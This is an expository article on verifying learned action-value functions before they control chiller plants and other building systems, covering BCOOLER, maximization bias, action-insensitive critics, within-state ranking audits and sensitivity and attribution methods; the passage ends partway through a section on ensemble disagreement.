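# Checking learned value functions before they control buildings and other physical systems

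## Learned value functions in building control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from records of earlier decisions and their results. Engineers have applied it to robots, games, industrial machinery, and the heating and cooling of large buildings. Many of these controllers use an action-value function, usually a neural network, which predicts the long-run result of taking a given action in a given state. The controller compares the predictions for different actions to choose what to do. Because its choices operate real pumps and compressors, the people responsible for a building have good reason to check the function before it takes control.

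### States, actions and values

A reinforcement learning controller acts on a system that control engineers call the plant. At each step, it reads the plant's state $s$, which in a building is a list of sensor readings such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It then takes an action $a$, such as setting a new target for a water temperature, and receives a reward $r$, a single number that scores what happened during the step. When the aim is to save energy, the reward is usually the negative of the energy used, so lower consumption earns a higher reward. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes.

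An action that is cheap now can be expensive later. If the water in a cooling system warms up for ten minutes, the machines use less power during those ten minutes and may have to work harder in the hottest part of the afternoon. For this reason the controller tries to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A discount factor of $1 - 1/T$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $T$ steps (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The controller in *From Data to Valves* (2026) sets heating and cooling valves every five minutes and uses $\gamma = 0.98$, so its horizon is about fifty steps, or a little over four hours.

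The action-value function, or $Q$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The subscript is easy to overlook. The same action in the same state can have a much higher value if a good policy takes over afterwards than if a poor one does.

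Designers fit the network to recorded experience. In the Monte Carlo approach, they add up the rewards that followed each recorded action and train the network to predict the total. Temporal-difference learning uses only the next reward and replaces the later ones with the network's own prediction for the next state. This makes it possible to learn about one policy from another policy's data, but it also trains the network partly on its own estimates, and Murphy describes how errors in those estimates can compound until they diverge.

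Given $Q$, the simplest policy picks the action with the highest score, $a = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s,a')$. If there are only a few possible actions, the controller can score them all. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) does this for a chiller with a thermal store, after masking the scores of actions that are physically impossible in the current state. However, a water temperature or a valve position can take any value in a range, so the controller cannot score every action. One solution is to train a second network, the actor, which outputs an action directly. The value network is then called the critic and is used to train the actor. *From Data to Valves* works this way. The alternative is to generate many candidate actions, score them all and keep the best.

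### The chiller plant

Large buildings often chill water in one place and circulate it to cool the air. Built Environment Plus' *Chilled Water Plant Optimization* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, cools the water, and pumps send it to units where air passes over cold coils. The water returns warmer, and the chiller moves its heat into a separate condenser-water loop. A second set of pumps carries the condenser water to a cooling tower, usually on the roof, where some of it evaporates and removes the heat. Evaporation can cool water only to the outside air's wet-bulb temperature, which depends on both temperature and humidity. When the wet-bulb temperature is low enough, some plants switch off the chiller's compressors and use outdoor air to cool the water, a mode known as free cooling.

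The building load is the heat that the plant has to remove. It comes from sunshine, outdoor air, people, lights and computers. Engineers measure it in tons, and one ton is about 3.5 kilowatts.

Building control has two layers. In the lower layer, small feedback loops adjust a valve or a fan speed until a measured quantity reaches its target value, called the setpoint. Above them, a supervisory layer chooses the setpoints and decides which machines run. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) finds that reinforcement learning can tune the feedback loops, replace them, work alongside a predictive model of the building, or supply the setpoints. The choice matters for checking because a controller that only supplies setpoints leaves the fast loops and any built-in equipment protections in place.

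A hand-written program normally does the supervisory job. It is called the sequence of operations in the trade, or more plainly a rule-based controller. The model rules that the engineering society ASHRAE (2021) publishes for chilled-water plants are fairly typical. In a common type of plant, another chiller starts if the supply water stays more than 2°F above its setpoint for 15 minutes. Each combination of running chillers must stay in place for at least 15 minutes. When another chiller starts, the valve in front of it should open slowly, because a sudden change of flow can make the chillers already running shut themselves off.

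Such rules are reliable but waste some energy. For instance, chillers use less energy when the condenser water is colder, but the cooling-tower fans use more to cool the water. The best water temperature depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running. A fixed rule can adjust to these only coarsely, whereas a learned value function might adjust more precisely.

### BCOOLER

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that does this. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane Technologies ran it for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Few systems of this kind have a detailed public description. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the two trials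 as its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. It excludes Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source for a reinforcement learning controller there, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in those data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists a later live deployment in a production data centre, reported in 2025.

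BCOOLER's state consists of 50 sensor readings, which the team selected from 176. Its action has 12 parts, and at one of the sites they had these ranges:

| Part of the action | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Water temperature setpoint, one for each of three chillers | 40–52°F |
| Number of chillers running with compressors on | 0–3 |
| Number of cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100°F |
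| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of condenser-water pumps | 1–3 |
| Chilled-water pressure difference | 12.5–20 psi |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1–3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0–3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52°F |

A neural network takes 62 inputs, made up of the 50 readings and the 12 parts of one candidate action, and makes 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are for quantities that have to stay within limits, such as a water temperature or a flow rate. The network predicts the highest value a quantity will reach in those 15 minutes if it has an upper limit, or the lowest value if it has a lower limit.

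This is a loose version of the textbook $Q$. It has no discount, it ends after three five-minute steps, and most of its outputs predict the extremes of sensor readings rather than returns. The team trained it on Monte Carlo targets because, they said, facility managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand than a discount factor, and temporal-difference learning handles maxima and minima poorly. The predictions assume whichever policy was running the plant when the data were collected. Because the horizon is so short, an action that saves power for a quarter of an hour but uses more in the following hour will score well.

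BCOOLER uses an ensemble of ten such networks. They share one architecture but start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Their predictions should roughly agree where the data determine the answer and vary more where data are sparse. For each prediction, BCOOLER uses the ensemble's mean, $\mu$, and standard deviation, $\sigma$. The team retrained the ensemble every day. A month of operation yields only about 10,000 examples, which is not many for a function of 62 inputs.

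Every five minutes the controller goes through the following steps, and it has about one minute to finish:

1. It generates candidate actions, most of them close to the current settings and a few further away. A coarse grid over all 12 parts would contain some ten million combinations. The site's 59 limits on actions, such as a highest permitted setpoint, rule out most of them, and the program caps the remainder at 100,000.
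2. It attaches the current sensor readings to each candidate and runs the ten networks.
3. It discards every candidate whose pessimistic prediction breaks a limit. For an upper limit $u$, a candidate survives only if $\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$, where the team set $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. A candidate with a predicted peak of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F comes to 45.1°F and drops out.
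4. Among the survivors it usually takes the candidate with the lowest predicted power use, after adding one standard deviation to each prediction as a penalty for uncertainty. About one time in twenty it explores: it draws a survivor at random, with better odds for candidates that look cheap, and here uncertainty counts in a candidate's favour, because trying such an action produces informative data.
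5. It sends the action to the building management system, the computer that runs the equipment. That system applies safety checks of its own and can alter the action. If no candidate survives step 3, the rule-based controller takes over.

Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to choose the number of running chillers and left the other settings to the search. They did this because site rules forbade switching a chiller on and off more than once in two hours, and a network with a 15-minute horizon cannot predict whether one fewer chiller will still be enough two hours later.

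### From a wrong prediction to a wrong setpoint

BCOOLER's value function and list of candidate actions determine what it does in a given state, apart from the hand-written rules and the occasional random draw. It has no separate policy network to inspect. If the value function wrongly predicts that an unusual combination of pumps and temperatures will use very little power, the controller will choose that combination, and the plant will run that way for at least five minutes.

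The program enforces the 59 limits on actions by never generating a candidate that breaks one, so they hold however bad the network's predictions are. The 24 limits on sensor readings hold only to the extent that the predictions are accurate. An error in the power prediction wastes energy, but an error in one of the 24 sensor predictions can make the program accept an action that overheats the supply water, or reject good actions until none remain.

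Searching also makes matters worse than the network's average accuracy would suggest. Murphy explains the effect, known as the optimizer's curse or maximization bias: for any set of noisy scores $X_a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a X_a\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$$

so the top score tends to be too good, and the action behind it may be there only because of a lucky error. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose 100,000 candidates would all use exactly the same power, and the network's error on each is an independent random draw with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The best-looking candidate would then appear about 4.4 percent cheaper than it is, and the whole apparent saving would be error. Real networks make similar errors on similar actions, which shrinks the effect, but the direction stays the same. A search over many candidates seeks out the places where the network is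 too optimistic.

BCOOLER's penalty for uncertainty counteracts this where its ten networks disagree. But all ten learn from the same records, so a misleading pattern there can lead them to the same wrong answer with a small standard deviation. Daily retraining also helps, because the outcome of a bad action goes into the next day's data, but only after the action has affected the building.

The harm a learned controller can do to a building depends on which machines it commands. The mildest is discomfort, with rooms that are too warm, or too humid because the cold coils also remove moisture from the air. A controller that runs fans and dampers, which BCOOLER did not, can also reduce ventilation too far. Cooling outdoor air in summer takes energy, so a controller rewarded for saving energy, with no limit on air quality, scores best with the dampers nearly shut. A controller can also damage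 equipment. Frequent starts wear out compressors, and ASHRAE's rules keep the flow through each chiller above the manufacturer's recommended minimum.

Loss of cooling is the most serious of these, and how serious it is depends on who is in the building. Morel (2026), in *Hospital theatres back up and running after heatwave woes*, reports that trouble with a rooftop chilled-water unit closed three of the seven operating theatres at Jersey's hospital during a heatwave in May 2026. The following month, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Heatwave Crisis* (2026), extreme heat disrupted MRI scanners, cancer treatment machines and computer systems at hospitals in England. Neither report mentions a learned controller, but both show what depends on cooling in a hospital. One of BCOOLER's sites contained a clinic.

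### Testing, proving and estimating

Engineers can look for errors in a value function before it controls anything, and the methods open to them yield different kinds of knowledge.

Testing means running the network or the controller on particular cases and comparing the results with expected ones. BCOOLER's developers wrote a suite of such tests for their network. A test shows whether the result is as expected in the case it covers, but provides only limited evidence about similar cases. Testing every case is infeasible because, with 62 inputs, a grid of ten values for each would contain $10^{62}$ cases.

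A proof can establish that a network or a controlled system satisfies a property, which is a precise statement that must hold for every state in a stated range. One property for BCOOLER's network might be that, for every load between 200 and 800 tons and every other reading within its normal range, raising all the chiller setpoints by 1°F never lowers the predicted supply water temperature. Once training is over, the network is a fixed mathematical formula, so a program called a verifier can analyze it over the entire range. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a violation. A verifier that is sound but incomplete may stop without doing either. A counterexample is a specific state that violates the property, or a specific trajectory (a sequence of states and actions over time) that does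 so. Engineers can examine a counterexample to work out whether the network is wrong or whether they wrote the property badly. A proof about the network covers only its formula, so the network could satisfy the property above for every state in the range and still misjudge the actual water temperature by five degrees.

Estimation is used for quantities such as how much energy the controller would use over a summer, or how often the supply water would rise above 45°F. It produces a number with a margin of error, based on past records, a simulator or a trial on the real plant. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that those conditions resemble the ones the controller will face. Even if the estimated rate of violations is very low, the controller may still respond disastrously to one rare state. Proof that a controller never breaks a limit also doesn't show that it saves any energy.

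## Testing whether the value function responds to its actions

An early version of BCOOLER's network predicted energy use well but was a poor guide to which action to take. When Luo and colleagues changed the action inputs and kept the sensor readings fixed, the predictions often stayed the same because the network relied purely on the state. The state alone was enough for a good prediction, since a plant with a heavy load on a hot afternoon uses a lot of power whatever its settings.

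Searching with such a network is useless. If 100,000 candidates all get nearly the same score, tiny errors determine which one ranks first. The predictions for the sensor limits fail in the same way, because the predicted peak water temperature is nearly the same for a chiller setpoint of 40°F as for one of 52°F. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and record. Training reduces this error, and it was low, so it did not reveal the problem.

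### Logs in which the actions follow the state

The cause was the training data. The team had no accurate simulator of the plant, so the network had to learn from the plant's records. At first, these records covered less than a year of operation under the rule-based controller, which is deterministic, so the same readings always lead to the same settings. Many settings never changed in the dataset, so the network could not learn their effects.

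Settings that do change can be just as uninformative if they always change together with the state. Suppose that a plant's power use in kilowatts is

$$P = 0.6\,L + 0.05\,F$$

where $L$ is the load in tons and $F$ is the condenser-water flow in gallons per minute. Suppose also that the rule always sets $F = 3L$. Every record then satisfies $P = 0.75\,L$, and at least three formulas fit the records perfectly:

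| Formula | Predicted effect of 200 more gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| $0.6L + 0.05F$ (the true one) | 10 kW more |
| $0.75L$ | No change |
| $0.9L - 0.05F$ | 10 kW less |

A controller using the last formula would push the flow to its upper limit, because that formula predicts that pumping more water saves power. Collecting more records under the same rule would not help, because all three formulas would fit those too. In general, if the rule sets $a = f(s)$, adding any function that equals zero whenever $a = f(s)$ to the network's output leaves the training error unchanged.

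Real logs are a little better than this, because operators sometimes override the rule and equipment does not follow it exactly. But this variation can be too weak to learn from. Even after Luo and colleagues redesigned their network, it failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects total energy use, although those pumps use a lot of power. They suspected that strong correlations in the rule-based controller's data were to blame, and later trained only on data produced by BCOOLER.

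Wrong signs also occur in practice. *ThermoForce* (2026) examines whether general-purpose forecasting models can predict temperatures inside a building controller. The most accurate model on recorded behaviour predicted the effects of cooling with the wrong sign.

*BuilDyn* (2026) shows that how well a model predicts the response to control depends heavily on its training data. It trained one model on a simulated building whose ordinary feedback controller held a heating setpoint of 22°C, and another on simulations that deliberately ramped the heating up and down. The first model scored 76 percent on a measure of this ability, and the second scored 96 percent. A larger model, trained on many buildings under ordinary control, scored only 54 percent, so data from more buildings did not make up for the missing variation.

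Control engineers call such deliberate variation excitation. *Very Exciting* (2026) recommends it because ordinary operation covers only a small part of the possible combinations of states and actions. However, *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) calls excitation often infeasible in occupied buildings, since it can make rooms uncomfortable and costs money. Many learned controllers therefore have to start from the kind of log that misled BCOOLER's network.

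A network trained on such logs may score all actions alike, but it may also wrongly give a very high score to an action that the logs never contain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the data contain nothing to correct such a score. Temporal-difference learning can then pass the overestimate on to the scores of earlier states.

### Differences between states and differences between actions

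A low error can hide a useless ranking because returns differ for two reasons. Some states are more expensive than others, and within one state some actions are more expensive than others. For a state $S$ and an action $A$ drawn from some distribution, the variance of $Q$ splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(S,A)\big) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q(S,A)\mid S]\big)}_{\text{between states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q(S,A)\mid S)\big]}_{\text{between actions within a state}}$$

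In a cooling plant, weather and load usually make the variance between states much larger than the variance within them. If 99 percent of the variance is between states, a network can explain that 99 percent by predicting each state's average and ignoring the action. In logs from a strictly deterministic rule, each state appears with only one action, so there is no variance within states and such a network can fit the logs perfectly.

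The controller compares actions in its current state, so its choice depends only on the within-state part. Adding 50 to every score in that state does not change the choice. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the selected action the same.

The squared error splits in the same way. Let $e(s,a)$ be the network's error and $\bar e(s)$ its average over the actions in state $s$. Then

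$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar e(S)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(e(S,A) - \bar e(S))^2\big]$$

The first term measures errors in the general level of a state's scores, which do not affect the ranking. The second measures errors in the differences between actions, which do. A small total guarantees only that the second term is small compared with the variation between states. It may still be larger than the real differences between actions. (For BCOOLER's 24 sensor predictions the level matters too, because the controller compares each of them with a fixed limit.)

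The table compares the true returns with the scores of three imaginary critics in an example with two states and two actions in each. One critic swaps the values of the two actions in each state, one gives both actions the state's average, and one has the same error of 10 in every score, so the differences between actions are still correct.

| | True return | Swapped | Average only | Wrong level |
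|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A, action 1 | −100 | −101 | −100.5 | −110 |
| State A, action 2 | −101 | −100 | −100.5 | −111 |
| State B, action 1 | −200 | −201 | −200.5 | −190 |
| State B, action 2 | −201 | −200 | −200.5 | −191 |
| Mean squared error | | 1 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Correlation with truth | | 0.9998 | 0.99995 | 0.999997 |
| Better action chosen | | Never | Cannot tell | Always |

The variance between states is 2,500 here, and the variance within them is 0.25. The critic that gets every choice wrong correlates almost perfectly with the true values. The only critic that chooses correctly has by far the largest mean squared error of the three. The Bellman error, which compares a network's value for one step with its own value for the next, can mislead in the same way when averaged over recorded actions.

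A better test compares actions within each state and only then averages over states. One can count how many pairs of actions the critic puts in the right order, or calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if the critic's order matches the true order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Regret measures what the mistakes cost. If $G(s,a)$ is the true return and $\hat a$ the action with the critic's highest score, then

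$$\text{regret}(s) = \max_a G(s,a) - G(s,\hat a)$$

All these measures need the true returns of several actions from the same starting point, but a real plant never returns to exactly the same state. The true $Q$ is hard to know for complicated tasks, so *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks its critics' accuracy on a toy problem with one state and a known formula for the value. A simulator that can save and restore its complete state allows a more realistic check.

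### An audit of a critic in a building emulator

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, carried out such a check. They used an emulator, a physics-based simulation, of a ventilation and cooling system for four office zones in Tokyo. Every five minutes the controller sets the four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan speed. They trained an actor and its critics with TD3, a common algorithm for continuous actions. Over five simulated summer days, the actor used 4.5 percent less electricity than a rule-based controller adapted from ASHRAE's guidelines, and it kept temperatures and carbon dioxide within their limits more of the time.

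The researchers then wanted to train a language model to control the same system, and needed a way to score the actions it proposed. The critic was the cheap option. It scored an action in 0.09 milliseconds, whereas simulating the rest of the day took 0.88 seconds, about 9,500 times as long. Before relying on the critic they compared it with the simulation:

1. They saved 30 states, one per hour from 08:20 to 17:20 on three July days that TD3's actor had controlled.
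2. For each state, the language model gpt-oss-20b proposed 16 actions. After removing invalid answers and duplicates they had 470.
3. For each action, the emulator restored the saved state, applied the action for five minutes, and let TD3's actor control the system until 18:00 with the same weather and occupancy. The sum of the discounted rewards, with $\gamma = 0.995$, is the quantity the critic should predict. Nothing in the emulator is random, so one run gives the exact value.
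4. They compared the critic's 470 scores with the 470 simulated returns, first all together and then state by state.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all 470 actions | 0.9995 |
| Mean rank correlation within a state | 0.450 |
| Pairs of actions in the right order | 69.0% |
| States in which the critic chose the best action | 7 of 30 |
| Mean regret | 0.3013 |

The high overall correlation comes mostly from differences between states. Each return adds up the rewards until 18:00, so a state at 08:20 has 116 five-minute intervals ahead of it and a state at 17:20 has eight. The critic's inputs include the time of day, so it could predict much of the return from that alone.

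Within a state, the critic did better than chance. A random choice among 15 or 16 candidates would find the best one in about two of 30 states. Missing the best action matters little if the chosen one is nearly as good, so regret is a more useful measure than how often the critic finds the best action. The reward subtracts 0.2 for each kilowatt in each minute, so a regret of 0.3013 is equivalent to about 1.5 kilowatts of extra power for one minute. If a controller lost that much electricity at each of the 120 decisions in a ten-hour day, it would use about 3 kilowatt-hours more, which is nearly 4 percent of TD3's daily consumption and close to TD3's whole advantage over the rule-based controller. This conversion is rough, since some of the lost return may have been comfort or air quality.

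TD3 had trained its critic on actions close to those of its own actor, but the candidates came from a language model, and many were quite different. Shioda and colleagues took 100 pairs of states and actions from TD3's operation as a reference and calculated how far each candidate lay from its five nearest neighbours among them. Of the 470 candidates, 364, or 77.4 percent, lay farther away than 95 percent of the reference pairs did. The critic may well rank actions better when they are close to those its own actor would take, which is where TD3 uses it in training. The actor's good performance suggests this, but the audit did not test it. The researchers also caution that the distances do not prove what caused the ranking errors. Missing information could also have caused them, because the critic receives only the action and 27 observed values, while the true return also depends on duct pressures,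 wall temperatures and other quantities that the controller cannot observe.

A controller that searches over candidates, as BCOOLER does, faces a similar problem because its sampling program generates some candidates that are unlike anything in the logs. An audit for such a controller should therefore rank candidates from that program. Shioda and colleagues give similar advice for training a language model. They recommend checking rankings within each state on actions from that model. The check can be quick, as they rejected the critic after a pilot with ten states and 160 proposed actions, in which it found the best action five times. The evidence comes from one critic in one emulator, and the 30 states come from only three days.

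### Changing one input at a time

Without an emulator, engineers can still examine how the network's predictions change with its inputs. The simplest method changes one part of the action by an amount $\delta$ and leaves everything else alone:

$$\Delta_j Q(s,a) = Q(s,\, a + \delta e_j) - Q(s,a)$$

Here $e_j$ is a change in only the $j$-th part of the action. If the result is close to zero for a setting that is known to matter, the network has not learned that setting's effect. BCOOLER's developers found their problem this way, then compared such differences with the effects engineers expected.

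Shioda and colleagues ran this kind of test on two language models, which had to predict temperatures and carbon dioxide five minutes ahead. In each of 12 states, they moved one actuator up and down by a quarter of its range, kept the other six fixed, and compared the predictions with the emulator's results. When gpt-oss-20b answered without reasoning first, it predicted the right direction of change in at most 2.1 percent of comparisons for each of four combinations of actuator and measurement. Before any training on the task, 128 of its 182 errors were exact ties, where it predicted the same value for both actuator positions. In one state, opening the outdoor-air damper wider lowered the carbon dioxide in a zone by 63 parts per million, but the model predicted 970.15 for both positions. Language models can therefore have the same fault as networks trained on building logs. With reasoning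 switched on, gpt-oss-20b was right in 42 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the combination. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in 37 to 98 percent without reasoning first.

A test can also change the actions over a period of time. *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (2026) gives forecasting models different 24-hour control plans for the same simulated house. The starting conditions and weather are the same for every plan, so any difference between the predicted temperatures comes from the plans.

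Some studies sweep an input over a wide range, as Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* with a learned controller for a tool factory's compressed-air system. They raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor and repeated the sweep at five fixed pressures. The controller's output rose smoothly with demand when the system had one compressor and in jumps when it had three, much as operators would expect when another compressor starts.

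Changing one input at a time misses interactions. Suppose that starting another cooling tower adds 8 kilowatts and lowering the tower-water setpoint adds 6, but doing both saves 10 because the chillers then run more efficiently. Each separate test makes its change look wasteful. To find the interaction, one has to change both inputs together and subtract their separate effects:

$$\Delta_{ij} Q = Q(a + \delta_i e_i + \delta_j e_j) - Q(a + \delta_i e_i) - Q(a + \delta_j e_j) + Q(a)$$

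If $Q$ is predicted power, this gives $-10 - 8 - 6 = -24$ kilowatts in the example. BCOOLER's 12 action parts form 66 pairs, which is manageable, but they also form 220 groups of three, and each group needs testing in many states.

The changed input may also be inconsistent with the others. The wet-bulb temperature can never be higher than the ordinary air temperature, so a test that raises only the wet-bulb reading can describe impossible weather. A test that cuts the number of condenser-water pumps from three to one but leaves the flow setpoint at 5,400 gallons per minute may require more flow than a single pump can deliver. The network will still output a value in these cases, but because they don't occur in the training data, that value is weak evidence of how the network behaves in operation.

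Gradients are the limit of very small changes. The gradient $\partial Q/\partial a_j$ is the slope of the prediction with respect to one part of the action, and standard software calculates the slopes for all inputs at once. For a deterministic plant, Shioda and colleagues write the true gradient as

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial a} + \gamma\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}$$

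where $s'$ is the next state and $V$ is the value of continuing from there with the existing policy. An action therefore matters in two ways: it changes the reward now, and it changes the state from which the plant continues. A network can get one of these right and the other wrong. It might, for example, have learned that a slower fan saves power at once but not that the rooms will then need more cooling later.

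Gradients depend on units, so comparing them requires scaling each one, for instance by the normal range of its input. They also describe the prediction only near one point. If a prediction stays flat and then jumps when another machine starts, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and finding the jump takes a larger change in the input. Pumps and chillers that are either on or off must be tested by switching them fully between the two states.

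To summarize many states, Bezold and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each gradient over 800 random states:

$$G_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

System pressure was the most influential input in every configuration, which makes physical sense. But the absolute value removes the sign, so if one applied the same average to the action inputs of a value function, a network with every effect backwards would score the same as a correct one. A strong response to actions can also come in large part from the training method rather than the plant. Some methods deliberately push down the scores of actions absent from the data, and *RankQ* (2026) points out that with enough training this can make the gradients excessively large.

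### Variance shares and importance scores

Variance-based indices vary the inputs over their whole range. For an input $X_j$, with $X_{-j}$ standing for all the others, the two standard indices are

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid X_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid X_{-j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}$$

$S_j$ is the share of the variance that input $j$ explains by itself. $T_j$ also includes its interactions with other inputs, since it measures how much variation remains when every other input is fixed. If $Q = X_1 X_2$ and each input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, both inputs have $S_j = 0$ and $T_j = 1$. An engineer who calculated only $S_j$ would conclude that neither input mattered, even though together they determine $Q$.

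$T$ for all the action inputs together is the within-state share of the variance from the earlier split, so it directly tests for action insensitivity, but the result depends on which actions are sampled. In logs from a strictly deterministic rule, fixing the state also fixes the action, so the share is zero however strongly the network responds to actions. The actions should instead come from the controller's list of candidates. The usual interpretation of the indices also assumes that the inputs vary independently. When load, weather and time of day move together, there is no unique way to divide the variance among them, and sampling them independently again produces the impossible combinations.

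Shapley values, usually calculated with a method known as SHAP, divide a single prediction among its inputs. For an input $j$ out of a set $F$,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{U \subseteq F\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|U|!\,(|F|-|U|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{U\cup\{j\}} - f_U\big]$$

where $f_U$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $U$ have their actual values. The formula averages the effect of adding input $j$ over every order in which the inputs could be added, so interactions count and the participating inputs share them. The remaining inputs need some value, however, and the software commonly takes it from other examples. Unless it respects the links between the inputs, it too evaluates the network on combinations that never occur.

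Different measures of input importance can rank the same network's inputs differently. In one of Bezold and colleagues' three-compressor configurations, the gradients ranked the nearest demand forecast above the current level of every compressor, while the Shapley values ranked one compressor's level above the forecast. In a controller trained for only five rounds, the Shapley values ranked that same compressor's level first, ahead of pressure. The researchers attribute this to arbitrary patterns in a controller that had barely learned anything. Such scores describe the network as it is, so judging whether the pattern makes sense requires separate knowledge of the plant.

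In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues applied SHAP to a learned controller for the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant. The controller cut energy costs by 15.7 percent in a simulated year it had not trained on. SHAP attributed its decisions mostly to temperatures inside the system, and little to the weather or the electricity price. Yet the controller used free cooling, which depends on the weather, whenever conditions allowed. The internal temperatures may already carry most of the information about the weather, in which case the weather readings would get low scores even though the weather matters a great deal.

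Redundant sensors are common. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, removed more than 70 percent of the sensors from a learned heating and cooling controller, and the reduced controller behaved much like the original. Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, note that an input to a neural network is rarely important on its own, and they rank inputs with a method that accounts for their correlations.

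Researchers also disagree about whether Shapley values suit reinforcement learning. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, reject them as unstable because a policy depends on sequences of states and actions rather than on separate contributions from each input. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats an agent's behaviour, outcomes and value predictions as separate things to explain. This distinction partly answers the objection, because a Shapley value for a single prediction is well defined regardless of what the plant does next. However, that value does not explain how a day of operation will unfold.

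Butt and colleagues chose to remove inputs and train again. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, describe the general principle, in which an input's importance is the predictive power lost when a model has to do without it. They note that fitting a reduced model for every input is the main cost. Butt and colleagues measured lost profit instead, for controllers that charge and discharge a battery in an office building with solar panels. The table gives the total profit in euros on the test data for three training algorithms:

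| Inputs | A2C | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 568.5 | 222.9 | −131.9 |
| Without the battery's charge level | −294.3 | −368.0 | 8.5 |
| Without current demand | 591.0 | 436.0 | 151.6 |
| Without the electricity price | 31.0 | 310.0 | −430.0 |
| Without humidity | 32.5 | 342.1 | −824.2 |

Removing humidity almost wiped out the A2C controller's profit and raised the PPO controller's by half. All three controllers did better without current demand as an input. Butt and colleagues take this to mean that demand is unimportant because the building has to meet it anyway. But training these controllers is erratic, and with only one figure for each combination of controller and removed input, it is hard to tell an input's importance from luck in training. Removing one input at a time also hides redundancy. If two sensors carry the same information, removing either one and retraining the network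 has little effect, so both appear unimportant.

The four studies of learned controllers by Bezold, Stobert, Stieger, Butt and their colleagues all explain policies. A policy takes in sensor readings and outputs an action, so its explanation shows which readings influence the action. The explanation cannot show whether a value function responds to its action inputs, because a policy network does not take a candidate action as input. For a controller that chooses actions by searching over $Q$, engineers have to apply the measures to the action inputs of $Q$.

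Luo and colleagues used importance scores for a more limited purpose, choosing BCOOLER's 50 sensor readings from the 176 available. Their method scores each input by combining how much the weights connecting it to the network change during training with the final weights, on the assumption that the weights of important inputs change more. Although the method is "variance based", it uses the variance of the weights and is unrelated to $S_j$ and $T_j$. The team found that the scores agreed well with a standard importance analysis for random forests, which average many decision trees.

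For each group of predictions, the team began with the few actions that engineers knew to affect it directly, then added a handful of sensor readings that had high scores and were not significant confounders. A confounder influences both the action and the result. For example, a higher load makes the rule raise the flow and also increases power use. Relying on engineers for the actions was sensible because the score measures what a network has used during training. An action that the network has not used gets a low score even if it greatly affects the plant, so selecting by score alone would have removed the inputs that the network needed to learn about.

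### Disagreement within an ensemble

BCOOLER's ten networks offer one more measure. With $K$ networks and a mean prediction $\mu$, their disagreement about an action is

$$\sigma(s,a)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

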